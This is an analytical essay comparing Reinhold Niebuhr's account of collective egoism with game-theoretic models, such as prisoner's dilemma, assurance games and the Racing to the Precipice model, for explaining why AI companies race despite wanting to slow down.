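# Collective Egoism and Game-Theoretic Models of AI Races Compared

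## Two explanations of why rivals take risks that none of them wants

Many of the people who build the most capable AI systems say the work is going too fast, but they continue to do it. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing AI development. The signatories include Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of its rival OpenAI. On September 12 the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. At the end of November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for limits on how smart AI may become relative to people. In the blog post explaining this, he also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI",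 as Landymore (2026) noted in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. Anthropic has put off its next big training run by at least six weeks, but the companies are still competing.

According to *Pacing the Frontier*, rivals take these risks because each company and each country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". Collective egoism and game theory would interpret that claim very differently.

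Christian realism treats self-interest and power as permanent facts of politics, rooted in human sin. Its leading figure was Reinhold Niebuhr (1892–1971), an American pastor and theologian. In *Moral Man and Immoral Society* (1932), Niebuhr argued that individuals struggle to overcome their egoism and that groups do far worse at it. He thought nations lack the individual's capacity for self-criticism. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Humility of Restraint* (2021), a study of Niebuhr's ideas on foreign policy, draws out two further points that are relevant to AI races. The first is that insecurity breeds fear, which strengthens nations' existing drive for power. The second is that people often fail to notice how much self-interest shapes their reasoning, so a policy that looks rational usually hides some egoism.

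Niebuhr wrote nothing about AI companies, so applying Christian realism to them requires extrapolation. A Christian realist might say that engineers who would choose caution if the choice were theirs alone work for a company that both fears its rivals and wants to beat them, and that nobody inside can quite tell the fear from the ambition. On this account, the engineers come to believe that the world is safer with their own company in front. They may be right, but the belief also suits the company, and loyal colleagues have little reason to examine it. The engineers can then sign a call for restraint in good conscience and continue their work.

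Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can explain this risk-taking even if clear-headed people run every lab (a company that builds leading AI models) and describe their own motives accurately. Each would still see that slowing alone hands the lead to a competitor and leaves the danger much the same, because the competitor will build the risky system anyway. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, wrote in a comment on the statement that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". On this view, a lab can consistently want everyone to slow down while it keeps racing, because racing is its best response to what the others are doing now.

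### A game with two labs

An example with invented numbers makes the second explanation easy to check. Two labs, A and B, each decide once whether to be careful or hasty, without knowing the other's decision. Higher numbers are better, and A's result comes first in each cell.

| | B is careful | B is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A is hasty** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If two labs are both careful, they get a safer technology and neither falls behind. If both are hasty, they face more danger and neither gains a lead. If only one is hasty, it takes the market from the careful lab, which still bears part of the risk.

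If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by being hasty. If B is hasty, A gets 0 by being careful and 1 by being hasty. Haste is better by one point in both cases, so A does not need to guess what B will do. B reasons the same way, so both are hasty and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection.

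The outcome in which both labs are hasty is also a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing its own choice alone. A lab that turned careful on its own would lower its payoff from 1 to 0. Mutual care is not an equilibrium, because a lab that turned hasty on its own would raise its payoff from 3 to 4. Promises do not help if nobody can enforce them, because the more firmly A believes that B will be careful, the more certain A can be of getting 4 by being hasty.

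The payoffs have to include everything a lab cares about, including its conscience. Suppose each lab counts the other's result as well as its own, at a fraction *w* of the weight. Against a careful rival, care is then worth 3 + 3*w* and haste 4. Against a hasty rival, care is worth 4*w* and haste 1 + *w*. Care is the better choice in both cases if *w* exceeds one third. So even this small trap depends on both the rules of the contest and players who care rather little what happens to each other. The standard account of races takes the players' indifference as given, while Niebuhr wanted to explain it.

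### When trust matters

The game changes if the payoff of 4 falls to 2 and the other payoffs stay the same. This might happen because a system built in haste is likely to fail its owner, so winning this way is worth less than sharing a safer technology. Care is then the better response to a careful rival, bringing 3 rather than 2, but haste is still the better response to a hasty one, bringing 1 rather than 0. This is an assurance game, in which each side prefers restraint if and only if it expects the other to show restraint.

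This game has two Nash equilibria, one where both labs are careful and one where both are hasty. Neither lab gains by switching alone in either case, and a lab that switched from haste to care alone would get 0. Which equilibrium they reach depends on what they expect of each other. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B being careful. A's expected payoff is then 3*p* from care and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, from haste, so care is better when *p* is above one half. In the original game, the expected payoffs are 3*p* from care and 1 + 3*p* from haste, so haste is better however much A trusts B.

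A lab also needs more trust in its rival as the prize for cheating grows. If the prize is 2.5 instead of 2, A must think B is at least two-thirds likely to be careful. At 3, A would have no positive reason to prefer care even if it were certain that B would be careful.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes "the classic prisoner's dilemma", in which a joint slowdown might make AI safer, but a company or government that slowed down alone could lose to the rest. That description fits both games. In each, labs do better if all are careful than if all rush (3 against 1), and a lab that is careful alone does worst. The games differ only in what a lab would do if it knew that its rivals were being careful, and neither Axios' description nor the employees' statement compares a lab's options in that case. AI companies may be in a prisoner's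 dilemma, but the complaint that no lab can slow down alone without losing does not establish that they are.

Some writing on states is closer to the assurance game. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that the American motive for racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, depends on the assumption that America's adversaries are racing too. Without that assumption, the motive disappears, which means that the payoff for racing while the rival holds back drops from 4 to below the 3 for mutual restraint. They also argue that the danger of war makes mutual restraint the best course for every state involved. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. But a government that believed a superintelligence would give it lasting dominance,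 at a risk it could accept, would assign a much higher payoff to racing while its rival holds back.

In an assurance game, false beliefs about a rival can start a race. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that China is currently racing to superintelligence, but warn that it may feel compelled to start if the story of a race takes hold. In the terms used above, the story lowers *p*, which makes haste the sensible response, and the story comes true. This cannot happen in a prisoner's dilemma, where haste is the better choice whatever a player believes about its rival. Niebuhr's self-deception could therefore matter in an incentive model if the game is one of assurance, because a lab that thinks too well of itself and too badly of its competitors could start a race that the payoffs did not require. This link is an inference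 from the arithmetic and is not evidence that any lab has made that mistake.

John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed *Pacing the Frontier* partly because it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Knowing that rivals would also like to slow down helps a lot in an assurance game but not at all in a prisoner's dilemma played once. But Schulman also wants labs to start designing the mechanisms, and an enforceable mechanism could help in either game by changing the payoffs.

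### Cause, blame and remedy

Arguments about AI races often confuse three questions that need separate answers: why rivals take these risks, whether anyone is to blame, and what would change their behavior.

An exchange from September 2026 shows that people can agree on what causes a race and still disagree about who is to blame. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom that makes AI's risks more acute. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed ("Yes, absolutely") but pointed out that Amodei's own company is winning the race. Karpf's complaint concerns responsibility and trust, and above all whether the industry should police itself. In a later essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) conceded that being ahead "also accelerates the field" but defended the company's record. Accepting the incentive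 explanation does not settle whether that defence succeeds.

In the table, a lab that breaks away from mutual care gains one point, while its rival loses three. The incentive explains why a lab would do this but does not show that it is acceptable, and most moral views would require further reasons to excuse it. Similarly, a Christian realist who traces the race to pride and fear has not yet shown that any particular executive deserves blame, since Niebuhr thought everyone shares these faults.

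Remedies are also a poor guide to causes. Suppose a government imposes and enforces a two-point penalty on every hasty lab. Haste now brings 2 against a careful rival and −1 against a hasty one, while care still brings 3 and 0, so care is the better choice in both cases. The rule would restrain labs that calculate coolly, and also proud and self-deceived ones, as long as they minded the penalty. Niebuhr traced the cause to human nature and still thought that only coercion could overcome self-interest in social life. So if a binding rule ends the race, Christian realists and game theorists could both say they had expected it.

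### When evidence favours one account

A correct prediction supports one account over the other only if the other does not make it too. A fact that was 90 per cent likely on both accounts leaves their relative odds unchanged, while a fact that was 80 per cent likely on one and 20 per cent likely on the other multiplies the odds in favour of the first by four.

Both accounts predict that labs will keep going even though they wish for a slower pace, and that fear of rivals will drive the race, so neither observation favors one account over the other. As the Carnegie Endowment study points out, Niebuhr had already described what scholars of international relations now call the security dilemma, in which one nation's concentration of power makes others insecure. He saw it in France's treatment of Germany after the First World War, which he thought mixed fear of extinction with love of power.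 His account therefore included incentives, but he thought they acted on a will to power that already existed.

A better test would give individuals and groups the same choices with the same payoffs. Niebuhr's argument implies that the groups would compete harder. The payoff table doesn't include the number of people in a lab, so it predicts no difference.

Both accounts can escape such tests if their defenders stretch them. Niebuhr held that even Britain's condemnation of Belgian atrocities in the Congo was motivated by a wish to pressure Belgium. He may have been right, but someone who reads selfish acts as egoism and decent acts as concealed egoism can't predict how a group will act. Game theorists can stretch their account by adjusting the payoffs. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites work by Barnhart on the US–Soviet space race that emphasises prestige as a driver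 of technological competition. A game theorist can always add prestige to the payoff for winning, then pride and spite, until the model fits whatever happened. For a fair test, researchers must specify the payoffs and the signs of self-deception before they look at the results.

### Niebuhr in writing about AI

Writers have only begun to apply Niebuhr to AI. The clearest case is *Comparing the Existential Threats* (2024), a paper for the annual meeting of the American Academy of Religion. It argues that Niebuhr's Christian realism offers a framework for the ethical concerns that both nuclear weapons and AI raise, and it draws on him to call for responsible action that admits human limits. The abstract presents Christian realism as a response to nuclear weapons and the Cold War, and it does not mention game theory. But Niebuhr's central claim about groups is older than the bomb, since he made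 it in *Moral Man and Immoral Society* in 1932.

Direct comparisons between Niebuhr and game-theoretic models of an AI race are hard to find. The AI literature draws mainly on other strands of realism. Rendall and colleagues use the security dilemma, and they cite a 2019 chapter in which Maurizio Tinnirello applies offensive realism to AI and global hegemony. Offensive realism holds that the lack of any authority above states pushes them to seek power, whatever their leaders are like, which makes it closer to the game-theoretic models than to Niebuhr.

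The closest comparison is in the Carnegie Endowment study, which is about foreign policy and does not discuss AI races. It compares Niebuhr with Kenneth Waltz, the political scientist who explained how states behave by the structure of the system they belong to. The study finds later theories like Waltz's elegant but thin next to Niebuhr's, though it concedes that Niebuhr left no single theory of international relations. A similar trade-off probably holds between Niebuhr and the race models. The models yield definite predictions from a few assumptions, while his account covers more of what people in a race think and feel but is harder to state precisely. This is an inference by analogy, as most point-by-point comparisons of the two accounts will be until someone who knows both literatures publishes them.

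## Niebuhr's explanation: why groups are more selfish than their members

Niebuhr worked out his view of groups in Detroit. He was pastor of a small church there from 1915 to 1928, while the car industry boomed and the city's population tripled. According to EBSCO's guide to his work, he was puzzled that the industrialists behaved as well in private life as the average laborer but ran their factories by the laws of market and profit, to which nobody could directly apply the simple teachings of Jesus. This account is consistent with game theory.

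Henry Ford defended his economic policies on humanitarian grounds, as Patterson notes in *The Making of a Christian Realist*, but Niebuhr saw them turn workers into cogs and bring Ford great profits. In a 1927 diary entry, after Ford had shut down production to change models, Niebuhr estimated that the new car had cost the workers at least $50 million in wages. He complained that "naïve gentlemen with a genius for mechanics" ruled hundreds of thousands of lives, and that the public took their moral claims at face value. Competition explains why a manufacturer would hold down costs, but not why he would think of himself as a benefactor. Niebuhr came to believe that the manufacturer's good opinion of himself helped sustain the harsh policy.

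In *Moral Man and Immoral Society*, the book that grew out of this experience, Niebuhr granted that people can consider interests other than their own and sometimes put another person's advantage first, and that a good education can widen their sympathy. He thought this was much harder, and perhaps impossible, for nations, classes and races. He called the self-interest of such groups collective egoism, and held that it is stronger and less restrained than the self-interest of their members. He was criticizing liberal clergy and social scientists, including the philosopher John Dewey, who expected education and goodwill to eventually settle conflicts between groups.

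### How decent people make a selfish group

Niebuhr makes several claims in one sentence of his introduction, and they are easier to judge separately. The first is that groups have less reasoning "to guide and to check impulse" than individuals do. A person who is angry with a neighbor can think again before acting because the anger and the second thoughts occur in the same mind, but a nation has no single mind where this can happen. Niebuhr argued that millions of people are held together mostly by emotion and force, so the few who think carefully about policy have to work against the feelings that unite the nation.

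Groups also have less capacity for what Niebuhr called self-transcendence, the ability to see oneself as one among others. Self-criticism depends on this ability, and Niebuhr saw little chance of ethical conduct without self-criticism. A group can criticize itself only through members who dissent, and the other members find it hard to tell dissent from dangerous disunity. Niebuhr remarked that nations crucify their moral rebels alongside their criminals.

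Distance also limits sympathy between nations, because sympathy depends on noticing what somebody needs and most citizens know foreigners only secondhand. When Niebuhr was writing, people had learned far more about the rest of the world from radio and cheap newspapers than their grandparents knew, but he saw little sign that nations treated each other better as a result.

Niebuhr thought that selfish impulses are also stronger in a group, not just less restrained, because individual egoisms have a cumulative effect when people unite them in a common impulse. To illustrate with numbers that are not Niebuhr's, suppose each of 1,000 people pushes left or right with a strength of one for some private advantage. If each picks a direction at random, most of the pushing cancels out and the net force is typically about 32, the square root of 1,000. If they all push the same way, the force is 1,000,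 even though nobody has become greedier. Niebuhr added that people who cannot get much power or glory for themselves can enjoy their nation's instead, so joining a group may also strengthen ambitions that ordinary life had kept small.

His most famous argument is that nations turn their members' unselfishness into national selfishness. A patriot who gives up comfort, or even life, for the country is more generous than someone who looks after only family and friends. But patriots attach few conditions to this devotion, and leaders can use it for purposes that no member would pursue alone. "Patriotism transmutes individual unselfishness into national egoism", Niebuhr wrote, and he kept returning to the argument in later writings, as David Bromwich observes in the London Review of Books. If he was right, recruiting kinder people will not necessarily produce a kinder group, because the group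 may simply use their kindness to pursue its own aims.

In terms of the payoff table, Niebuhr's collective egoism is the claim that *w*, the weight a lab gives its rival's result, falls when people act as a group. Care is the better choice when *w* exceeds one third. Suppose that the engineers, dealing with the rival's engineers as individuals, would each set *w* at one half. Against a careful rival, care would bring them 4.5 and haste 4. Against a hasty rival, care would bring 2 and haste 1.5, so they would all be careful. Now suppose that the same engineers, deciding together on their lab's behalf, act as if *w* were one tenth. Care then brings 3.3 against a careful rival and 0.4 against a hasty one, while haste brings 4 and 1.1, so the lab is hasty.

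More intelligence would not necessarily make groups less selfish. Niebuhr held that in any social conflict, people's reasoning serves their interests to some degree. People use their intelligence to find arguments for what they already want as well as to find what is true, so a more intelligent group may become better at defending its advantages without becoming more just. This was his main disagreement with Dewey. It also led him to think that moral and rational persuasion alone would never remove an injustice that benefits a powerful group.

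### Why hypocrisy is normal

Niebuhr thought hypocrisy was perhaps the most significant moral characteristic of a nation. A nation asks for its members' loyalty because it is theirs, and for their approval because it stands for values that anyone could share, such as freedom or civilization. The first claim appeals to emotion and the second to the mind, and they conflict whenever the nation's interest diverges from those values. A government that admitted the conflict would lose either the loyalty or the approval, so it has to present its interest as a service to mankind, and most of its citizens are glad to agree.

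One of Niebuhr's examples was the Spanish–American War of 1898. The United States went to war in the name of freeing Cuba and ended it owning the Philippines. President William McKinley wrote of obligations that victory had imposed, as though the country had no choice. Niebuhr did not treat every such statement as a plain lie, because he considered hypocrisy and self-deception closely related. He described both as ways people persuade their own better judgment to accept what they would reject if they saw it undisguised.

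A nation that cared nothing for justice would have no reason to pretend to be just, so a nation's hypocrisy shows that its members still have a conscience. Niebuhr thought the best one could expect was for nations to live up to some of their moral claims by serving wider interests while they pursued their own.

Niebuhr supported his 1932 argument with history and observation, choosing cases that suited him, so they don't show how large the difference between groups and individuals is or how often it is absent. His groups were also mostly nations and social classes, which people rarely choose and cannot easily leave. Employees can resign from a company, and its chief executive can reconsider a plan alone, whereas no single person can do this for a nation. But the people who resign are often the ones who disagreed, which leaves fewer critics inside. A company that recruits people to save the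 world also asks for something closer to patriotism than most employers do. Finding out whether collective egoism is weaker in such a company than in a nation would require empirical evidence beyond Niebuhr's texts.

### Why people never have enough power

*Moral Man and Immoral Society* explains how egoism grows in groups, but it says less about why individuals are egoistic. Niebuhr took up that question in his 1939 Edinburgh lectures, which became *The Nature and Destiny of Man*, with the first volume published in 1941. Religion Online's *Existential Anthropology* describes it as the work that brought together all the strands of his earlier thinking.

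Niebuhr's argument starts from the fact that people are both finite and free. They depend on nature, know only a little and die, but they can also step outside their situation in imagination, foresee dangers and picture possibilities without limit. They are anxious because they will die and can foresee it. If either condition were missing, they would not worry about death. Patterson, in *Man the Sinner*, quotes Niebuhr's comparison with a sailor climbing a mast, who is anxious about both the crow's nest above him and the waves below.

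Niebuhr thought anxiety lay behind both creative and destructive work. He called it "the internal precondition of sin" (quoted in Time's *Faith for a Lenten Age*), but he did not regard it as a fault. An anxious person could in principle trust God and accept being insecure. Instead, people mostly try to make themselves secure by seeking power over nature and each other, and their will to live becomes a will to power.

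This search has no natural end, because each gain that removes one insecurity creates another. People who have climbed high have further to fall and more people to fear. Niebuhr observed that wealthy people are the ones who dread poverty and famous people the ones who dread obscurity. According to Christianity Today's *Reinhold Niebuhr's Concept of Power* (1962), he also thought that people credit their achievements with more security than these provide and hide from themselves how destructive the achievements may be. In a passage that Ohio State University's *Spiritual Anthropologies and Sustainability* reproduces, he blames modern technology, one of these achievements, for tempting people "to overestimate the possibility and the value of eliminating" their insecurity in nature.

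The payoff table, by contrast, treats a lab's ambition as fixed. Winning is worth 4, and a lab that gets 4 has what it wanted. If Niebuhr was right, 4 will seem enough only until the lab gets it, and then the lab will find that it needs more.

Niebuhr used "pride" to mean the attempt to escape finiteness, and he distinguished four forms of it. Pride of power is the most basic. Intellectual pride is the claim that one's knowledge is final, and people who have it notice the limits of other people's perspectives but miss the same limits in their own. Moral pride is judging everyone by one's own standards. Niebuhr blamed it for the worst cruelties in history, because people who are sure of their own goodness feel few limits on what they may do. Spiritual pride adds the belief that God endorses those standards.

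This scheme is harder to test because, as Patterson explains, pride of power can come from feeling secure in a strong position or insecure in a weak one. If both can lead a group to grasp at power, then finding that a confident lab and a frightened lab are both racing does nothing to confirm the theory. A good test has to look for something more specific than a desire for power.

### Deceiving oneself first

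People deceive themselves because the self does not deserve all the devotion it receives. They know they are each one among billions, yet they give their own interests far more than a one-in-billions share of attention. Niebuhr thought nobody could live comfortably while fully aware of this, so people tell themselves that their interests matter to everybody. They tell others the same thing, but he held that the main purpose is to convince themselves, and that other people's agreement helps them do so.

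Dishonesty accompanies self-love but does not cause it, so correcting someone's false beliefs would not remove the motive that produced them. Patterson reports that Niebuhr considered the deception neither pure ignorance nor pure dishonesty. Someone who was merely ignorant would accept a correction, and a liar would already know the truth. The self-deceiver is in between, half aware of a fact and busy with other things. Niebuhr relied on introspection and history, but later psychologists have tested how common such self-deception is.

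Group pride grows out of individual pride and then exceeds it. An individual self is too small to justify much devotion, but it can attach itself to something larger and longer-lived, such as a nation. People can call their country the hope of mankind and sound respectable, though the same claim would sound absurd if they made it about themselves. In Patterson's quotation, Niebuhr calls the group "more arrogant, hypocritical, self-centered and more ruthless" than the individual. Modest people can take part in this without noticing any change in themselves, because they are proud of the group and not, strictly speaking, of themselves.

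The psychologist Carl Rogers disagreed with Niebuhr that individuals love themselves too much. After thirty years as a therapist, he concluded that people's chief trouble is loving themselves too little. Patterson suggests that Niebuhr might have called such self-contempt pride in disguise, but that would be a poor answer because it would turn any evidence against the theory into evidence for it. Patterson also offers a better answer, which draws on another response to anxiety that Niebuhr called sensuality, in which people flee from their freedom instead of exaggerating it. According to Ohio State University's account, they often do this by immersing themselves in someone else's vitality. An employee who hands over all judgment to an inspiring company would fit that description. So Rogers could be right about many individuals, and groups could still be proud if unsure members supply devotion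 and more confident ones decide what to do with it. This combination is an inference, and Patterson thinks the two men's findings cannot really be reconciled.

### Inevitable, and still to blame

Niebuhr held that sin is inevitable but not necessary, and that people are responsible for it. These claims sound contradictory, because if everyone in an anxious situation grasps at power, the situation appears to make them do it, and blame seems pointless.

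Niebuhr denied that the situation alone makes people sin. Anxiety is a temptation, but it leads to pride only in somebody who already lacks trust. He took a phrase for this from the Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard, "Sin presupposes sin". Time magazine traces the idea back past Adam to the devil, whom Niebuhr understood as a symbol of an evil that exists before any human acts. As a causal explanation, this never reaches a first cause, because each wrong choice depends on an earlier one. Niebuhr knew that, but he accepted some strain on logic because he was sure that everybody sins and that people could have done otherwise. People who look back honestly on what they did feel remorse, which would make no sense if they had had no choice.

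Niebuhr also used self-deception as an argument against the doctrine of total depravity. People who must invent a justification before acting still know, at some level, that the act needs one. So the dishonesty that makes them worse also shows that they are not wholly corrupt.

Predicting that people will do wrong need not excuse them when they do. We can confidently predict that almost everyone who drives for forty years will glance at a phone at some point, but no particular glance is forced, and a driver who hits a cyclist while looking at one is still responsible. Niebuhr's claim is stronger, because he thought some self-interest enters even into people's best actions.

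Niebuhr spoke of an equality of sin and an inequality of guilt. Everyone tends to sin, but people with more power do more harm by it and bear more guilt. A Christian realist can therefore hold the chief executive of a leading AI lab more responsible than a junior engineer without assuming that the engineer would have behaved better as chief executive.

### A narrower gap between individuals and groups

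Niebuhr later decided that he had been too kind to individuals. In *Man's Nature and His Communities* (1965), he repeated a young friend's remark that a better title for the 1932 book would have been *The Not So Moral Man in His Less Moral Communities*. By 1941 he was already describing individuals as proud and self-deceiving, much less moral than in his 1932 book. This narrowed the moral gap between a person and a group, although he still thought groups were worse.

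He also changed his mind about the cause. In 1932 he had attributed much of the problem to natural impulse, which groups are not rational enough to control. By 1941 he rejected the idea that the inertia of nature could explain it and blamed pride, which comes from the same freedom that makes reason possible. His earlier explanation implies that an AI lab full of scientists who write careful memos to each other should do better than most groups, but if the cause is pride, the scientists may just use those memos to justify the lab's selfishness.

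In the 1965 book, Niebuhr regretted using the term "original sin" for what he could have called persistent self-regard. He still thought the term was correct, but it had put off the secular readers he most wanted to convince. People who don't believe in God can still accept much of his account, including that anxious people seek power, that power brings new anxieties, and that people flatter themselves about why they want power. The idea that faith could free people from this cycle is harder to put in secular terms.

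Both versions start from human nature. In *Democracy and Sin*, the National Association of Scholars describes human nature as Niebuhr's first-order problem and politics as his second-order one. Waltz started instead from the structure of relations between states, and the historian Herbert Butterfield started from the mutual fear that can trap even well-meaning governments.

### An illustration: the lab that had to win

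The following story is an illustration. The lab is imaginary, and Niebuhr never wrote about such a company.

A dozen researchers reasonably fear that a careless company will be the first to build very powerful AI. They conclude that people who understand the danger should be at the front of the field, where they can set standards and influence governments, so they start a lab called Tiller. To have any influence, Tiller has to build powerful AI too.

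Niebuhr would not have called this decision foolish. In *The Irony of American History*, he argued that the United States could meet its responsibility to other nations only by risking the guilt of using the atomic bomb, and he was impatient with people who thought they could avoid guilt by dreaming of a perfect world order. The founders may be right that somebody responsible has to do something dangerous, but he would have warned them against thinking that this made them innocent.

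Tiller's leaders decide they need a six-month lead over the careless company to give them time to test each system properly. Two years later they have it, but they now also have customers, investors and a reputation as the lab that does things right, all of which they could lose. Six months seems too short. They decide a year would be safe, and they use the six months to work toward it instead of testing.

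The staff are idealists. Most of them could earn more elsewhere, and none would cheat a colleague for a promotion. When a release is late, they give up their weekends, and when it is still late, they agree to drop a round of testing. They gain nothing personally from this, so it does not feel selfish.

An engineer at Tiller proposes a three-month delay. Her manager calmly asks whether she has thought about what will happen if the other company gets there first. The question is fair, but it would be fair for any proposed delay, whatever the state of the system. After it has ended several conversations, she stops raising the matter. A year later she leaves for a university, and Tiller replaces her with someone who admires its mission statement.

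At the start, Tiller's leaders said it would be useful to have some careful people at the front, which is reason enough to take small risks. The risks are now larger, and the leaders have come to believe that the outcome for humanity depends on Tiller getting there first. They say so in private as well as in public. When the rival company delays a product to run more tests, people at Tiller assume the product wasn't working, but they attribute Tiller's own skipped tests to the pressure it was under.

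Then the careless company becomes careful. It hires good people, adopts Tiller's own testing rules and lets outsiders check that it follows them. Tiller's original reason for haste is gone. Its leaders are briefly relieved, then start to worry about a different company, in another country, that they know little about. Everyone involved keeps working at the same speed with a clear conscience.

An incentive model could explain most of these decisions, including the last one if the new company is a serious threat or the market is still worth winning. The story therefore does not show that Niebuhr's explanation is better. To find a difference between the two explanations, we could look at how the leaders set their targets, what they do with evidence about rivals, and what happens when a threat goes away.

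### Five predictions

The five predictions below are derived from Niebuhr's theory, though he did not list them himself. They are given with the findings that would count against each.

1. *Striving outlasts the threat that justified it.* If people seek power to calm an anxiety that power cannot calm, they will find a new reason to race when the old one disappears. It would count against this if a leading lab slowed down in proportion as its rivals stopped or fell far behind, and stayed slow. The test is fair only if the prize for racing has shrunk too, since a lab with a rich market still to win has an ordinary reason to hurry.

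2. *Justifications grow with the stakes, and the people who give them believe them.* A small risk needs only a small excuse, while a risk to everyone needs a mission to save everyone. Private records in which leaders coolly described their motives as commercial, while telling the public about humanity, would count against the second half, because that would be ordinary lying. Claims that stayed modest as the risks rose would count against the first. Stakes do sometimes really grow, however, so researchers would have to compare what a lab's leaders say with the judgment of informed people who have nothing to gain.

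3. *People judge rivals more harshly than themselves for the same conduct.* They should see a rival's haste as a sign of character and their own as a response to pressure. One could test this by describing a single decision to employees of two labs and changing only the name of the company that made it. Equal ratings would count against Niebuhr. Harsher ratings for a rival would support him only if the employees had no better evidence about their own company's safeguards than about the rival's.

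4. *People compete harder for a group than for themselves, and loyalty makes the difference larger.* Niebuhr would be in trouble if groups competed no harder than individuals for the same payoffs, and his argument about patriotism would be in trouble if the most devoted members were the ones who restrained the group. After the revision of 1965 a moderate difference would be enough for him. Psychologists have run experiments close to this one.

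5. *Goodwill qualifies competition but does not end it.* Niebuhr expected groups to make real concessions to conscience, and he expected these to give out when they threatened the group's position, which is why he looked to coercion and a balance of power for remedies. Two opposite findings would count against him. One is a group of rivals that kept up an expensive restraint for years with no enforcement and no advantage to themselves. The other is a race in which nobody gave up anything at all for the sake of safety, even when it would have cost them little. "Expensive" needs a figure in advance, such as a share of revenue or a number of months' delay.

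## The incentive explanation: game-theoretic models of an AI race

An incentive model explains conduct by assuming that actors choose what best serves given goals, in light of what others will do. The two-by-two table of careful and hasty labs is about the smallest such model possible. Larger models let the amount of safety vary, add rivals and change what the rivals know. They are still crude, but they yield predictions about when a race will be dangerous that nobody could derive from Niebuhr's work.

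### How much safety a team gives up

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Their report came from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and appeared in a journal in 2016, and later modelers of AI races regularly start from it. Its rules are short:

- Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, which chance sets anywhere between 0 and a maximum, *μ*.
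- Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- A team's score is *c* − *s*, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' precautions make no difference.
- A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds.

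Enmity, *e*, is how much a team loses when a rival succeeds. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, while at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum *μ* measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. A team can gain at most one point by dropping all its precautions, so if *μ* is 10, most weak teams cannot catch a strong one however reckless they are. If *μ* is well below 1, a reckless team can beat almost any careful one.

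Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and his colleagues thought this was close to the situation in 2013, when organizations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. The teams are then all in the same position, so in equilibrium they choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*.

To find *s*, let one team cut its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*. Its score rises by *ε*, which raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* to the team and letting a rival win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, so each extra win brings *es*, and the cut brings *ε* × *es*/*μ* in all. But the team would have won anyway in 1/*n* of cases, and in those cases its AI is now more dangerous by *ε*. That costs *ε*/*n*. Teams go on cutting while the gain is larger than the cost. The gain shrinks as they cut, because a less safe victory is worth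 less, and they stop when *es*/*μ* equals 1/*n*. This gives

*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or *s* = 1 if the formula gives more than 1.

With two teams, *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, each team chooses *s* = 1/2, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Both teams would be better off if they both chose complete safety, since each would still win half the time and there would be no disaster. But if only one team chose complete safety, it would almost always lose. If enmity is only 0.5, the formula gives *s* = 1 and there is no risk of disaster.

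### Why it can be safer not to know

If each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', the equilibrium changes to *s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again with a maximum of 1. For two teams with *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, each sets its safety at half its capability. A weak team is unlikely to win unless it takes risks, and it has little to lose by taking them because it will seldom be the one that builds the AI.

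Strong teams do not make up for this by being more careful. The strongest possible team, with a capability of 1, chooses a safety level of 0.5, the same level every team chose when nobody knew anything, and all weaker teams choose less. This happens because corner-cutting by weak teams bunches the scores together. Scores now range over half a point instead of a whole point, so the same small cut in safety is twice as likely to change who wins. The better of two teams has a capability of 2/3 on average, and hence a safety level of 1/3, so the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent.

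If every team knows every team's capability, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level depends on its lead, Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake it only by dropping its own safety below *s* − Δ. Winning would then be worth less than *s* − Δ to the runner-up, while losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The runner-up gives up if *s* is no higher than Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, or complete safety if its lead is large enough. With two teams and *μ* = 1, the average lead is 1/3, so at *e* = 1 the average safety level is again 1/3 and the chance of disaster is 67 per cent.

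The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these chances of disaster when *μ* = 1:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

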